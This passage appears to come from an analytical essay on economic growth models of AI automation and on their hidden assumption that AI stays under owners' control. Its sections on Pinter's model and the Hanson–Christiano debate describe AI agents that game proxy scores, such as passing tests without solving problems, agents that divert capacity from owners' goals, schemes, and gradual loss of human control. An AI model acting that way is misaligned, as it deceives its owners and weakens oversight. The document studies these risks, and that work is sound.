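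Neither parameter depends on alignment. Once a training run is large enough for a task, the model counts the task as one AI can do, and the only remaining question is cost. A system that can write a legal contract but slips in clauses its user never asked for would still count as able to draft contracts.

### When automated research becomes explosive

Davidson returned to the research route in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which builds a semi-endogenous growth model where research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. The model has two loops. In the technological loop, progress in each research sector helps the others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the combined strength of the two loops outweighs the tendency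 of ideas to get harder to find.

The way the loops combine is easiest to see with a single research sector, which is much simpler than their network. In the research equation from the first section with φ = −1, technology A grows at the rate S / A², where S is research input. Each time A doubles, S has to quadruple to keep progress from slowing down. With human researchers, that would take a workforce four times as large. If AI does the research, better algorithms let the same computers do twice as much of it, which provides one of the two doublings S needs. The economy has to provide the other by doubling its stock of computers. If rising output pays for more than a doubling, growth accelerates, and if it pays for less, growth slows.

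Davidson and colleagues simulate economic growth using a model calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which output in the equations becomes infinite. They also find that this result holds despite bottlenecks, the tasks that AI cannot yet do, if automation advances fast enough.

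This is consistent with Trammell and Korinek, since the economic loop and some automation elsewhere support the automated research. But it complicates the idea that control becomes a problem only after AI has taken over most jobs. In the simulation, people still do most of the work outside software research, while AI does all the research that produces better AI. The input S includes only research that advances technology as the model's users understand it, so direction has to hold in the one sector where no people work. The economic loop also requires appropriation, because output can finance this research only if it reaches someone who chooses to spend it on research.

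### How GATE turns investment into work

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) represents the whole loop in detail, and anyone can change its assumptions in an online tool. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, where "endogenous" means the model itself determines investment and technical progress. Its three modules cover AI development, automation and the wider economy.

The AI development module turns money into effective compute. Spending can go into hardware, hardware research or software research. In *GATE*, one dollar spent on a leading AI chip in small quantities bought about 10^18 operations a year, but costs rise steeply when the whole world tries to expand at once, because chip factories take years to build. About 30 percent of the hardware stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. For software the research equation is

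growth of software efficiency = θ × S^(−b) × I^λ,

where S is now software efficiency, I is spending on software research, θ and λ set how productive that spending is, and b measures how much harder further gains become. Hardware efficiency follows an equation of the same form. Both approach upper limits, and a separate cap on total computing power allows for the heat that computers give off.

Epoch AI's model uses money as the input to research, partly because money can pay for human or AI researchers, so the model doesn't have to track them separately. This also means that a dollar of research spending buys the same amount of progress whoever does the work, and whether or not people can check it. Better chips improve only new purchases, whereas better software improves every machine already running. An update that made AI systems less obedient could spread just as widely, but the model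 describes software only by its efficiency.

The automation module uses effective compute both to train AI systems and to run them. Training creates systems that can do more tasks, along the path described above with Davidson's FLOP gap. Running the systems, called inference, performs those tasks. Training and inference compute can partly substitute for each other. With one of the values Epoch AI considers, using 100 times as much compute to run a system extends its abilities as far as a training run ten times larger would. This substitution has limits, so more inference compute won't enable a system to do a task that is far too hard for it.

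The model expresses the work done by AI as a number of "digital workers". For each automated task i,

digital workers = compute assigned to task i / compute needed per worker.

If customer support receives 10^22 operations a second and it takes 10^15 to match one human worker, the economy has ten million digital support workers. The compute needed per worker rises exponentially with task complexity, but for hard tasks it falls when the trained system is larger.

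As in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the third module adds human and digital workers together within each automated task and combines tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one. Output is

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ,

where T is the combined input of all tasks, K is ordinary capital, F is a fixed factor such as land, and α and μ set the importance of the last two. Technology A stays constant. AI therefore raises output by adding workers, and the research that it speeds up is confined to AI hardware and software. As automation advances, growth comes to resemble that of an AK economy.

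### The planner's investment rule

A single planner makes all the decisions in GATE. The planner chooses how to divide output between consumption and four kinds of investment, how to divide compute between training and digital workers, and which tasks people should do. The aim is to maximise

∫ e^(−(β−n)t) × u(c) dt, with u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η),

where c is consumption per person and n is population growth. The discount rate β measures impatience, and η measures how strongly people prefer a smooth path of consumption to a low level now and a high one later. In words, the planner adds up the satisfaction that a representative household gets from consumption over all future time, giving less weight to later years.

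The budget is

L × c + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K ≤ Y,

where L is the number of people and the four investment terms are computing hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner invests as long as the extra consumption this brings later is worth more than the consumption people give up now. In models of this type, leaving aside the costs of rapid expansion, that implies

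growth of consumption per person = (r − β) / η,

where r is the return on investment. For example, with a return of 30 percent, a discount rate of 2 percent and η equal to 1, consumption per person should grow by 28 percent a year. With η equal to 2, it should grow by 14 percent. High expected returns thus make it worthwhile to cut consumption sharply today, provided that the household will be the one to enjoy the proceeds.

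Epoch AI's finding that attracts most attention is that investment in the world's supply of compute may exceed 10 percent of world GDP, which it describes as about 50 times the level when it released the model in March 2025. The model's planner invests heavily well before AI produces much because it expects vast returns. With the default settings, it immediately assigns 20 percent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development.

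In these projections, the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with conservative assumptions about research. Automation takes roughly ten years, during which growth is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent, or about 6 to 60 percent a year. Growth rises steadily as automation proceeds and accelerates most when AI already does a large share of the tasks. These results hold despite the bottlenecks between tasks, but they depend on every task being automatable with enough compute.

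By October 2026 the world had not moved a fifth of its output into AI. This counts against GATE's default path as a forecast, since the investment comes at the start of that path. The world economy was also not growing at twice its usual rate, but this is only weak evidence against GATE, because the high growth rates belong to a phase of automation that the world has not reached and that has no fixed date. Epoch AI itself calls the investment prediction unrealistic. It attributes such results to simplifications, such as the assumption that AI without a body can replace people in every task, when in practice it will often need robots. It presents the model's outputs as conditional results whose general pattern is more reliable than the numbers.

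The planner is also more certain than real investors are. In the basic version, it knows exactly how much compute each further step of automation will take. In an optional extension, it doesn't know this and revises its beliefs as automation proceeds. Some of the possible paths stop short of full automation, and the planner learns only gradually which path is the true one. Investment then tends to be lower or later. No extension makes the planner uncertain about whether people will receive the output. The next section covers how that kind of doubt might lead to too much or too little investment.

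### The control assumption in GATE

Direction enters GATE through the formula for digital workers. All compute assigned to a task produces work on that task, and the limit on total compute has room for only two uses:

compute for training + compute for digital workers ≤ total effective compute.

A modeller could relax the assumption by adding a third use of compute, for compute that AI systems divert to other purposes, or by raising the compute needed for one worker's worth of useful output. The model uses the same formula whether AI does 10 percent of tasks or all of them, and it does not account for the loss of human workers who might have noticed that the output was wrong. It therefore assumes that owners' control lasts as automation increases.

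The model's budget and objective both assume that people receive the output. The only consumption in the budget is people's, and the planner cares about nothing else. Output could in principle grow just as fast if AI systems did some of the consuming, or if a planner with other aims chose the investment. But "optimal" investment would then mean something different, because investment is optimal only for whoever gets to consume.

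The introduction to *GATE* lists limitations of each module, including that it leaves out data as an input to AI, fixes the set of tasks, has no technical progress outside AI, and treats what people want to buy simply. Neither this list nor the limitations in Epoch AI's announcement include alignment. Epoch AI says it uses a planner to avoid arbitrary choices about how markets for AI will work. That is a sensible reason, but the planner also removes ownership from the model, so there is no transaction in which an owner could fail to get paid.

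A referee who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI recommended publication and praised its treatment of technical progress, but raised several objections that bear on control. GATE has an optional "wedge" that makes the planner undervalue research, because companies capture only part of the benefits of their discoveries. The referee argued that research also has harmful side effects that companies don't pay for, including political instability and loss of control over weapons and biological hazards, so it is not obvious that companies invest too little in research. A wedge that made the planner overvalue research would be a natural first step towards including these harms in the model.

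The referee also criticised the fixed relationship between people and AI. An AI system that starts by doing routine work for experienced staff may later manage or replace them. GATE would represent this only as more digital workers in more complex tasks, but whether people assign work to the AI system or it assigns work to them makes a large difference to direction.

A third objection was that the economy accumulates algorithms and specialised machines rather than digital workers, since a "worker" exists only while someone runs the software. This distinction clarifies what owners have. Owning a data centre gives them machines and electricity, but how much useful work they get depends on what the software does when it runs, and GATE sets that by formula.

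### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

GATE has no version in which people keep AI from acting alone. RAND, an American research organisation, has published a comparison that does. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, sets two stylised futures for an advanced economy side by side, from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job, including research, and firms can copy them as needed. The production functions are

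Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α),

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ω × N))^(1−α),

where L is human labour, N is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of human workers that one agent is worth. The number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware, K_c:

N = χ × K_c.

The conversion factor χ is the number of full-time AI workers that each unit of compute can support. It can rise after a "takeoff" year, which Sytsma places between 2026 and 2030, because firms then run more agents as compute gets cheaper. A 90 percent fall in the price of compute raises χ tenfold in the strongest case and by about 26 percent in the weakest.

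Research works in a similar way. In Tool World, AI tools make a human researcher between 10 and 90 percent more productive, while in Agent World an AI researcher does the work of between 1 and 20 human ones. Ideas get harder to find in both worlds. Each simulation fixes the share of GDP spent on computing hardware at a value between 0.3 and 10 percent, rather than having someone choose the investment rate as GATE does.

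Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different combinations of the uncertain parameters. These are the results.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual GDP growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual GDP growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |
| Mean GDP in 2045 (Tool World = 1) | – | 1.00 | 3.55 |

On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and the median difference is 2.6 points. The results table puts Agent World's economy at 3.55 times the size of Tool World's by 2045, though the surrounding text gives the ratio as three, 3.6 or nearly four in different places. A few extreme simulations account for much of the 3.55 figure. An economy that grew at Agent World's median rate for 20 years would end up only about 1.65 times as large as one that grew at Tool World's median rate.

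Agent World grew more slowly in about 2 percent of simulations, by about 0.1 percentage points. In these cases compute was scarce and agents were inefficient. Sytsma found that the conversion factor χ best explained the growth gap. The share of GDP invested in compute and the research ability of AI agents were also important.

The most influential number, χ, is also among the least certain. Sytsma lets it vary by a factor of a thousand, from one agent for every 100,000 units of compute to one for every 100. A unit is the work that a computer performing 10^15 operations a second does in a day. Sytsma also cites an estimate that the human brain works at the same rate. If agents needed only that much computation, one unit would be enough for about four of them working ordinary office hours. Even the most favourable value in the simulations therefore assumes that an agent needs roughly 400 times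 as much computation as the brain estimate implies. The growth gap could be much larger if agents came close to the brain's efficiency.

The assumption that AI stays under its owners' control enters through χ and ω, which together convert hardware into work that adds to GDP. Sytsma never lets ω fall below one, so each agent contributes at least as much as an average worker. If agents spent half their effort on something their owners did not want, ω would be half as large. An agent with the ability of one human worker would then have an ω of 0.5, which is outside the range the simulations cover.

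Sytsma states this assumption openly, unlike Epoch AI in its lists of limitations. Agent World assumes "successful resolution of AI safety and alignment challenges", and its agents work reliably for human ends. Sytsma adds that the analysis would have a problem if the returns to AI labour went mainly to AI systems instead of human society. The assumption therefore covers both whose ends the agents serve and who receives the returns to their labour.

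Sytsma gives three reasons for assuming that AI stays under its owners' control. The first is to estimate what is at stake if people solve the technical problems. The second is that the case for Tool World becomes stronger if AI agents cannot be reliably aligned. The third is that growth and alignment are each easier to assess when studied separately. The first two reasons are persuasive, but the third works only if alignment is all or nothing. If agents can be partly misaligned, the growth estimate changes because some of their work is not output that people want.

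Growth rates improve only slightly when AI agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce. When they make up at least 90 percent, annual growth by 2045 is far higher than in Tool World, though different parts of the report put the gap at anywhere from more than 15 to more than 30 percentage points. Only a very large number of AI researchers can make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so most of the benefit comes once people do almost none of the research, which is also when durability is least certain. A society that kept enough human researchers to do a quarter of the work would give up much of the gain.

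### The price of forgoing agents

Sytsma also calculates the economic loss from choosing Tool World, measured as the extra output it would need for a planner to be indifferent between it and the alternative. The calculation discounts future output at 8 percent a year and allows for different levels of risk aversion.

| Planner's risk aversion | Extra output Tool World needs | As a multiple of 2025 GDP |
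|---|---|---|
| Low (0.5) | 23% | 2.8 |
| Moderate (2) | 18% | 2.2 |
| Very high (10) | 10% | 1.2 |

The safety, stability or other benefits of Tool World would therefore have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of GDP at the 2025 level. For the United States, the lower figure is about $32 trillion. These costs look small beside an economy 3.55 times as large, partly because the two worlds diverge mainly in the second decade, when discounting has already reduced the value of the difference. A risk-averse planner also gives little weight to the few simulations with extraordinary growth. If the growth gap persisted after 2045, the cost would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

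Sytsma regards the threshold as fairly low, given that preventing a catastrophe could be worth far more. The calculation includes no probability of catastrophe, and a later section covers how to price one. It also measures welfare by output, whereas GATE's planner values consumption. Output that pays for more agents therefore counts towards welfare even if nobody ever consumes what those agents produce. This makes the calculation especially dependent on appropriation, because GDP could rise just as much, and Agent World would score just as well, if people received very little of that output.

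### Regulation and alignment as brakes

Before GATE, two of its creators, Erdil and Besiroglu, examined the case for explosive growth more broadly in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which considers 12 arguments for and against the possibility that AI will speed up growth roughly tenfold. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they give even odds that this will happen by the end of the century and stress how uncertain the estimate is.

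Erdil and Besiroglu say that regulation and the difficulty of alignment could slow growth. Governments might restrict the training or use of AI, and companies might hold back systems that they cannot trust with important work. Erdil and Besiroglu think most of the objections they discuss are unlikely to be decisive, but they leave open how strongly governments will respond.

Compute-centred models can represent a constraint on growth with little change. In GATE, a modeller could reduce investment in compute or delay the automation of some tasks, which would slow growth, but people would still receive all the output. Misalignment in systems that companies have already deployed might instead reduce what people get from growth without changing measured growth, so it could be entirely absent from a forecast that covers only whether growth will reach 30 percent.

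Any limit on the pace of AI development must also withstand the incentive to lift it. Sytsma estimates that bringing forward by one year the date when agents can begin to replicate themselves is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP in the median simulation, again with a discount rate of 8 percent. Each month is therefore worth about 5 percent of GDP, or roughly $1.4 trillion for the United States. Sytsma warns that the estimate leaves out how haste might undermine the safety work on which Agent World depends. Companies and governments that believed the estimate would still feel considerable pressure to go ahead before solving the control problem, which the estimate assumes is already solved.

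## When AI diverts part of its capacity

Sytsma's agents and GATE's digital workers do only the work their owners assign. The simplest way to relax this assumption is to suppose that AI uses a fixed share d of its capacity for something nobody wants, while owners still pay for all of that capacity. A coding agent, for example, might spend part of its time making software look finished when the customer needs it to work. Direction then partly fails, but appropriation still holds because people receive everything that AI produces for them.

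### A fixed share of capacity

The following calculation is an illustration and, like the benchmark economy it extends, comes from no published model. If AI diverts a share d, a firm has to pay for 1/(1 − d) units of capacity to get one unit of useful work. AI labour therefore costs 11 percent more when d is 10 percent, and twice as much when d is 50 percent. In the benchmark economy, where people save half of output and machines yield 0.40 of their value each year, growth becomes

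0.5 × 0.40 × (1 − d) − 0.05.

| Share diverted | Cost of useful AI work | Growth per year | Consumption in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 15% | 402 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 13% | 242 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 10% | 111 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 5% | 27 |
| 75% | 4.00 | 0% | 5 |

Growth reaches zero only when AI diverts 75 percent of its capacity, because replacing worn-out machines takes just a quarter of the economy's investment. If people saved 25 percent of output instead of 50, growth would start at 5 percent and stop when AI diverted 50 percent. Consumption falls much more than the growth rate suggests. With 10 percent diverted, people consume 40 percent less in year 20 than they would with no diversion, because part of the lost output would have paid for more machines.

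If the price of compute stays the same, diversion also raises Restrepo's ceiling on wages. The translator in the earlier example earned 20, the cost of replacing her with 1,000 units of compute at 0.02 each. If AI diverts 10 percent of its capacity, a firm needs 1,111 units to replace her, and the ceiling rises to 22.2. In general, diverting a share d multiplies the ceiling by 1/(1 − d).

The price of compute stays the same if diversion affects only one firm or occupation. If all AI systems divert 10 percent, a unit of compute yields only 0.018, and in Restrepo's model its price falls to match. The translator earns 20 again. Her wage has risen by 11 percent relative to the price of compute, but it buys no more goods. In an economy that also uses ordinary equipment, investors would move some money out of compute, its price would fall by less, and wages would rise by between zero and 11 percent.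 In each case the ceiling on wages doesn't rise as the economy accumulates more compute, so the labour share still tends to zero.

### Diversion as a response to incentives

A fixed d cannot explain why AI would divert 10 percent of its capacity rather than 1 or 90. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026) derives the share from the incentives of the AI agents that firms use. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, but the paper gives his own views.

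His economy consists of many small, identical firms, each with AI capacity A. An AI agent divides this capacity between useful work a and an unauthorised task b. The firm's human owner then hires workers, whose total number is fixed. Output is

Y = T × a^γ,

where T combines technology with the fixed workforce, and γ, which is below one, measures how strongly output responds to useful AI work.

After production, a common loss may hit all firms at once. Its probability q rises with total diversion X:

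q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. An AI agent might damage another firm's systems, or a fault at one firm might spread through software that many firms share. If the loss occurs, people keep only a fraction ρ of their income.

The AI agent chooses b to maximise

m × profit + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀),

where m = 1 − q + ρq is the fraction of profit that the firm can expect to keep. The second term is a "proxy score", a reward for something that resembles success but is worthless to the owner, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The parameter ψ sets how much this score counts, and b₀ sets how quickly the reward from further diversion declines. An honest attempt that fails, such as an unsuccessful search for a bug, does not count as diversion.

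The owner knows the agent's objective but can neither change it nor enforce how the agent uses the capacity. Once firms have hired all available workers, an agent that diverts anything settles where

m × γ × Y / a = ψ / (b₀ + b).

The left side is the expected profit from one more unit of useful work, and the right side is the extra proxy score from diverting that unit. The agent never diverts everything, because firms in this economy cannot produce without AI, which makes the last remaining unit of useful work extremely valuable.

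Market prices partly restrain this diversion. Suppose AI agents throughout the software industry start spending more of their capacity on passing tests. Firms then have less useful AI work for engineers to build on, so they want fewer engineers at the going wage, and the wage falls until every engineer has a job again. Total output and profit are lower than before, but one more unit of useful AI work now adds more profit, because it is scarcer and the engineers who work with it are cheaper. An agent that gives some weight to its firm's profit therefore has more reason to do useful work, an effect Pinter calls the price-discipline channel. An agent that valued only its proxy score would not respond to prices.

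The common loss has the opposite effect. When AI agents divert more capacity, the loss becomes more likely, so firms can expect to keep less of their profit. But a proxy score, such as a coding agent's test score, does not fall when a common loss later wipes out the firm's income. Useful work therefore becomes less rewarding relative to the proxy task, and agents divert even more. This feedback disappears if a common loss cuts the proxy score by the same proportion as profit, although diversion would still make the loss more likely.

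### Why low and high diversion can coexist

With a fixed loss probability, the model has one equilibrium. When the probability depends on diversion, each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, and more than one set of expectations can turn out to be correct. Pinter gives an example with A = T = 1, γ = 0.2, b₀ = 0.1, ψ = 0.023, ξ = 5 and ρ = 0.01, in which AI agents divert about 3, 35 or 87 percent of capacity, depending on the equilibrium. The other figures in the table follow from his equations.

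| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Output before any common loss | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Profit from one more unit of useful work | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.05 |
| Probability of a common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Fraction of profit a firm can expect to keep | 86% | 18% | 2% |
| Expected profit kept from one more unit | 0.177 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Proxy reward from diverting one more unit | 0.177 | 0.051 | 0.024 |

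Price discipline is strongest in the high-diversion equilibrium, where an additional unit of useful work earns five times as much profit as in the low-diversion equilibrium. But firms can expect to keep only 2 percent of that profit, compared with 86 percent in the low-diversion equilibrium, so the agents have little reason to return to useful work. If the same agents, with the same objectives, all expected low diversion, they would divert only 3 percent of their capacity.

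The middle equilibrium is unstable in the sense that if agents keep replacing their forecast of total diversion with the level that the forecast produces, a small error near 35 percent grows. Under the same process, a small error near 3 or 87 percent shrinks toward zero. The model does not specify how a real economy would move between equilibria.

A small change in the agents' objective can also remove the good outcome. If ψ is at most 0.020, zero diversion is an equilibrium, so an AI agent can have a misaligned objective without acting on it. If ψ is above roughly 0.027, the only equilibrium has high diversion. The example uses a ψ of 0.023, so an increase of less than a fifth would push the economy from 3 percent diversion to around 90 percent.

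The example's assumptions are extreme. A common loss destroys 99 percent of output, and diverting a tenth of all capacity has a 39 percent chance of causing one. Halving ξ guarantees a single equilibrium. The example shows that agents with modestly misaligned objectives can produce a very bad outcome in competitive markets, but it doesn't show how likely the necessary conditions are.

### Too much investment, and sometimes too little

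In a second version of the model, human owners also choose how much AI capacity to install. They know their own agents will divert some of it, but each owner is too small to affect wages or the common risk. Pinter compares an owner's return on another unit of capacity with the return to people as a whole, and divides the difference into three "wedges".

- The price wedge arises because all firms together bid up wages when they expand. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than any single owner expected.
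- The incentive wedge arises because that diversion makes a common loss more likely, which gives every agent a further reason to divert.
- The direct risk wedge is the greater chance that people lose part of their income.

All three are negative when agents divert some capacity and the risk feedback is not strong enough to feed on itself. A small coordinated cut in AI capacity then makes people better off. In one example, owners install 1 unit of capacity, although about 0.86 would be best for people as a whole. At 1 unit, adding capacity lowers human welfare by 0.200 per unit and raises it by only 0.141.

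This is a reason to doubt that the very high investment in the GATE model would be optimal, since its planner expects every unit of compute to do its assigned work. If owners could prevent diversion entirely, all three wedges would vanish and private investment would be at the right level. If firms instead commit to hiring workers before their AI agents divide up the capacity, the price wedge vanishes but the two wedges that come from common risk remain.

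The result can reverse when AI agents work in more than one industry. Suppose a final product combines software with consumer devices, and the device industry installs more AI. Devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises. Software agents then earn more for useful work and divert less. In Pinter's numerical example, software agents divert about 61 percent of their capacity and device agents 0.25 percent. Adding a unit of capacity in software raises total diversion by 0.634 units, while adding a unit in devices lowers it by 0.021 units.

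The market therefore invests too little in devices and too much in software. Expanding the device industry raised welfare in 25 of the 27 combinations of proxy rewards tested. In 14 of those 25, it also lowered total diversion. In the other 11, the gain from better use of software capacity outweighed the extra risk. This reduction in diversion depends on people needing both products. If buyers can easily replace software with devices, expanding one industry no longer makes the other's work valuable enough to draw capacity back from diversion.

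A charge on AI capacity can therefore help or harm, depending on what it applies to. In the example, a small charge on software raises welfare, a charge on devices lowers it, and a uniform charge raises it, but by less than the software charge does. The gains are small. A uniform charge equal to a tenth of the average marginal cost of installing capacity is worth as much as a permanent 0.047 percent increase in consumption. He warns that setting different rates for different industries would require careful estimates of the model's parameters, which nobody has made.

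### Paying for better control

So far, owners have been unable to influence the proxy weight ψ. In an extension of the model, they can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for a coding agent to get credit for software that only seems to work. Each additional unit of verification cuts ψ by the same proportion, and the cost rises with the square of the amount of verification.

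Owners can buy too much verification, even though some of the benefit goes to other firms. When all firms verify more, they produce more and compete harder for workers, which raises wages and makes useful AI work less profitable. Each owner overlooks this effect, so without common risk, owners would buy slightly too much verification. With common risk, more verification also makes losses less likely, so owners may buy too much or too little.

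Shifting a little of firms' spending from AI capacity to verification has a clearer result. The remaining agents do as much useful work as before but divert less. The common loss becomes less likely, which encourages still more useful work. Pinter shows that such a shift raises human welfare if diversion contributes to common risk, the feedback is not too strong, and owners were already making the best choice for themselves. This recommendation concerns only how firms divide a given budget, so it is narrower than a call for more safety spending. Owners in the model buy verification with goods, as they buy capacity, so the model leaves out whether people would have enough time or skill to do the checking.

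The number of firms that rely on the same AI provider may also matter. Each agent in the basic model is too small to affect wages or risk, but a single controller directing the AI at many firms would take its effect on both into account. Diversion lowers the client firms' wage bills, which makes it more attractive to the controller, but it also threatens all the clients' profits, which makes useful work more attractive. More concentrated control can therefore raise or lower diversion, depending on how sensitive the common risk is.

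### What happens as AI takes over

The important question for full automation is whether price discipline persists as AI does more of the work. Pinter examines this by varying the share of tasks that still need people while holding installed AI capacity constant.

| Share of tasks that need people | Capacity diverted | Output | Wage | Probability of a common loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 11.4% | 100 | 100 | 5.5% |
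| 60% | 8.6% | 103 | 95 | 4.2% |
| 55% | 6.6% | 105 | 89 | 3.2% |

Diversion falls as automation advances, because useful AI work can do more and an agent therefore gives up more profit by diverting. But automation also weakens price discipline. Labour plays a smaller part in production, so a fall in wages does less to make useful AI work more profitable. The table compares economies with the same amount of AI, all well short of full automation.

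Under full automation, wages no longer restrain diversion. In an AK economy such as the benchmark, another unit of machinery yields 0.40 however much of the stock AI diverts, so the return on useful work does not rise as the capacity left for it shrinks. Relative prices could still draw capacity from one industry to another, but they would not restrain AI systems that diverted the same share from every industry. Prices are therefore only a weak reason to expect moderate diversion once people are no longer essential to production, though they are a stronger one before then.

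The risk of loss also depends on how much AI capacity households accumulate. In a dynamic extension, households save a constant share of their income and turn it into AI capacity that lasts one period. Each new unit brings its own agent and proxy task. In Pinter's example, a common loss destroys 20 percent of income, so households can afford 20 percent less AI capacity in the next period. Useful AI becomes scarcer, agents divert less, and the probability of another loss falls from 4.88 to 2.97 percent. As saving rebuilds the stock, diversion and risk return to their old levels.

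Growth in AI capacity makes the economy more dangerous, for the same reason that a loss makes it safer for a while. In this extension, a larger stock leads agents to divert a larger share as well as a larger amount, at least near a stable equilibrium. The probability of a loss depends on the total amount diverted, so if capacity grew twentyfold, as it does over 20 years in the benchmark, common losses would become much more likely even at a constant share. His economy settles at a steady level instead of growing this way, and he leaves open whether private investment would be excessive over time.

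In each version of the model, people still own every firm and receive all wages and dividends. The model relaxes the assumption that owners direct what AI does, but keeps the assumption that they receive what it produces, except when a common loss occurs.

### Parameters from language models

To gauge realistic magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models to assess an imaginary British economy with 10,000 identical software firms over one year. He collected three responses from each of the models, which were labelled GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), Grok 4.7 (xAI) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google). He mainly asked how much capacity AI agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10 percent, and how much income people would keep after such a loss.

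| | Range of the 12 central assessments |
|---|---|
| Diversion without common risk (response) | 1 to 6.5% |
| Probability of a common loss at 10% diversion (response) | 0.5 to 2.5% |
| Income kept after a loss (response) | 80 to 90% |
| Diversion in equilibrium (calculated) | 1.01 to 6.63% |
| Probability of a common loss in equilibrium (calculated) | 0.10 to 1.33% |

All 12 sets of answers imply a single equilibrium with low diversion. Feedback from common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to the share of capacity diverted. Diversion at these equilibrium levels would reduce growth in the benchmark economy from 15 percent to between 13.7 and 14.8 percent.

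The responses also included 36 scenarios, two of which imply probabilities of a common loss of about 68 and 83 percent, respectively. Combining pessimistic values from within the ranges of a single response can also produce three equilibria, with diversion of zero, 8.5 and 28 percent. No language model had proposed that combination, and the exercise does not establish how probable it is.

These figures are very weak evidence. As Pinter points out, the results show low diversion mostly because the language models gave low estimates of it. The models had no measurements of diversion to draw on, and their answers defined it differently, some as manipulating tests inside a firm and others as interfering with shared systems. Pinter could not verify the exact model versions, and some of the later responses mention earlier messages even though each was supposed to come from a fresh conversation.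 The 12 answers are also far from independent, because they came from only four models, probably trained on much of the same text. The answers are useful for showing how the equations behave at moderate values, and Pinter describes the exercise as exploratory.

### Whether agency losses stay bounded

Economists have studied a similar problem among people for decades. In a principal–agent problem, one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose actions are hard to observe. The agent can earn an "agency rent", a payment beyond what the principal would need to offer if she could see everything. The principal may also get less of what she wanted.

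Hanson draws on this work in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a blog post about a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In it, AI pursues easily measured goals instead of what people want, and some systems seek influence for themselves, until people lose control. Hanson replies that agency losses probably grow in proportion to the activity. If an owner gets twice as much value from her agents, she loses about twice as much to their failures and still gains overall.

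This in effect assumes that d is constant. If so, the illustration above supports him, because the economy still grows at 13 percent a year with 10 percent diversion.

He also denies that more capable agents are more dangerous. Agents in economic models are usually perfectly rational in pursuing their own interests, yet they earn only modest rents. He argues that a 12-year-old monarch who needs people to run the kingdom is not obviously worse off if the available advisers become cleverer. He therefore thinks anyone who considers AI radically different should have to explain why.

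The difficulty with this argument is that those models protect the principal. Most assume that a court will enforce any contract and that the principal can make the agent worse off for breaking it. They also tend to assume that she knows which actions are open to the agent, even if she cannot see which one it takes. A child monarch relies on judges, guards and rival advisers, who are all people with reasons to stop a disloyal minister. If AI did those jobs too, enforcing a contract with one AI system would depend on the loyalty of other AI systems. Models in which the agent is far more capable than the principal are rare, so the lack of disastrous results in the literature is weak evidence about that case.

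Even writing the contract is difficult. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the reward that a developer specifies for an AI system to a contract that cannot cover every situation. Because the specification is incomplete, people cannot be sure what the system is optimising. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, had earlier proposed that developers learn from the legal and economic study of such contracts. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) goes further and argues that economists have already defined much of what AI researchers call scheming, the secret pursuit of other goals. All three works, like Hanson, treat the economic theory as relevant to AI, but its relevance does not settle which of the theory's assumptions AI would satisfy.

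Hanson could reasonably reply that owners who could not enforce anything would presumably stop delegating, so widespread use of AI would itself suggest that enforcement worked. But this holds only if owners notice the problem while they can still do the work another way, which is the durability part of the control assumption. They must also bear the losses themselves. In Pinter's model, owners know that their agents divert capacity but keep using them, because useful AI work is profitable and most of the common risk falls on others. Large losses can therefore occur even when no single agent collects a large rent.

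Hanson's list of what makes agency relations difficult suggests that AI would be easier to control in some ways and harder in others. Owners can easily replace software, which gives them an advantage, but copies of one system may be good at hiding information and coordinating, which puts owners at a disadvantage. To extend his conclusion to full automation, Hanson would need to show that the diverted share stays roughly constant when AI also does the monitoring and enforcement. It would help to show that firms' losses grow no faster than the work they delegate as they hand more of it to abler systems.

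Hanson's critics have to show how enforcement breaks down before owners withdraw the work, or how small losses build up into large ones. Pointing out that an assumption might fail is not enough. One possible mechanism, which a later section examines, is that AI systems could keep and reinvest modest rents. Hanson seems right to place this burden on his critics in an economy where people still run the courts and audit the accounts. His position is much weaker for an economy where people do neither, because the literature he appeals to contains hardly any such cases.

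### Evidence from 2026

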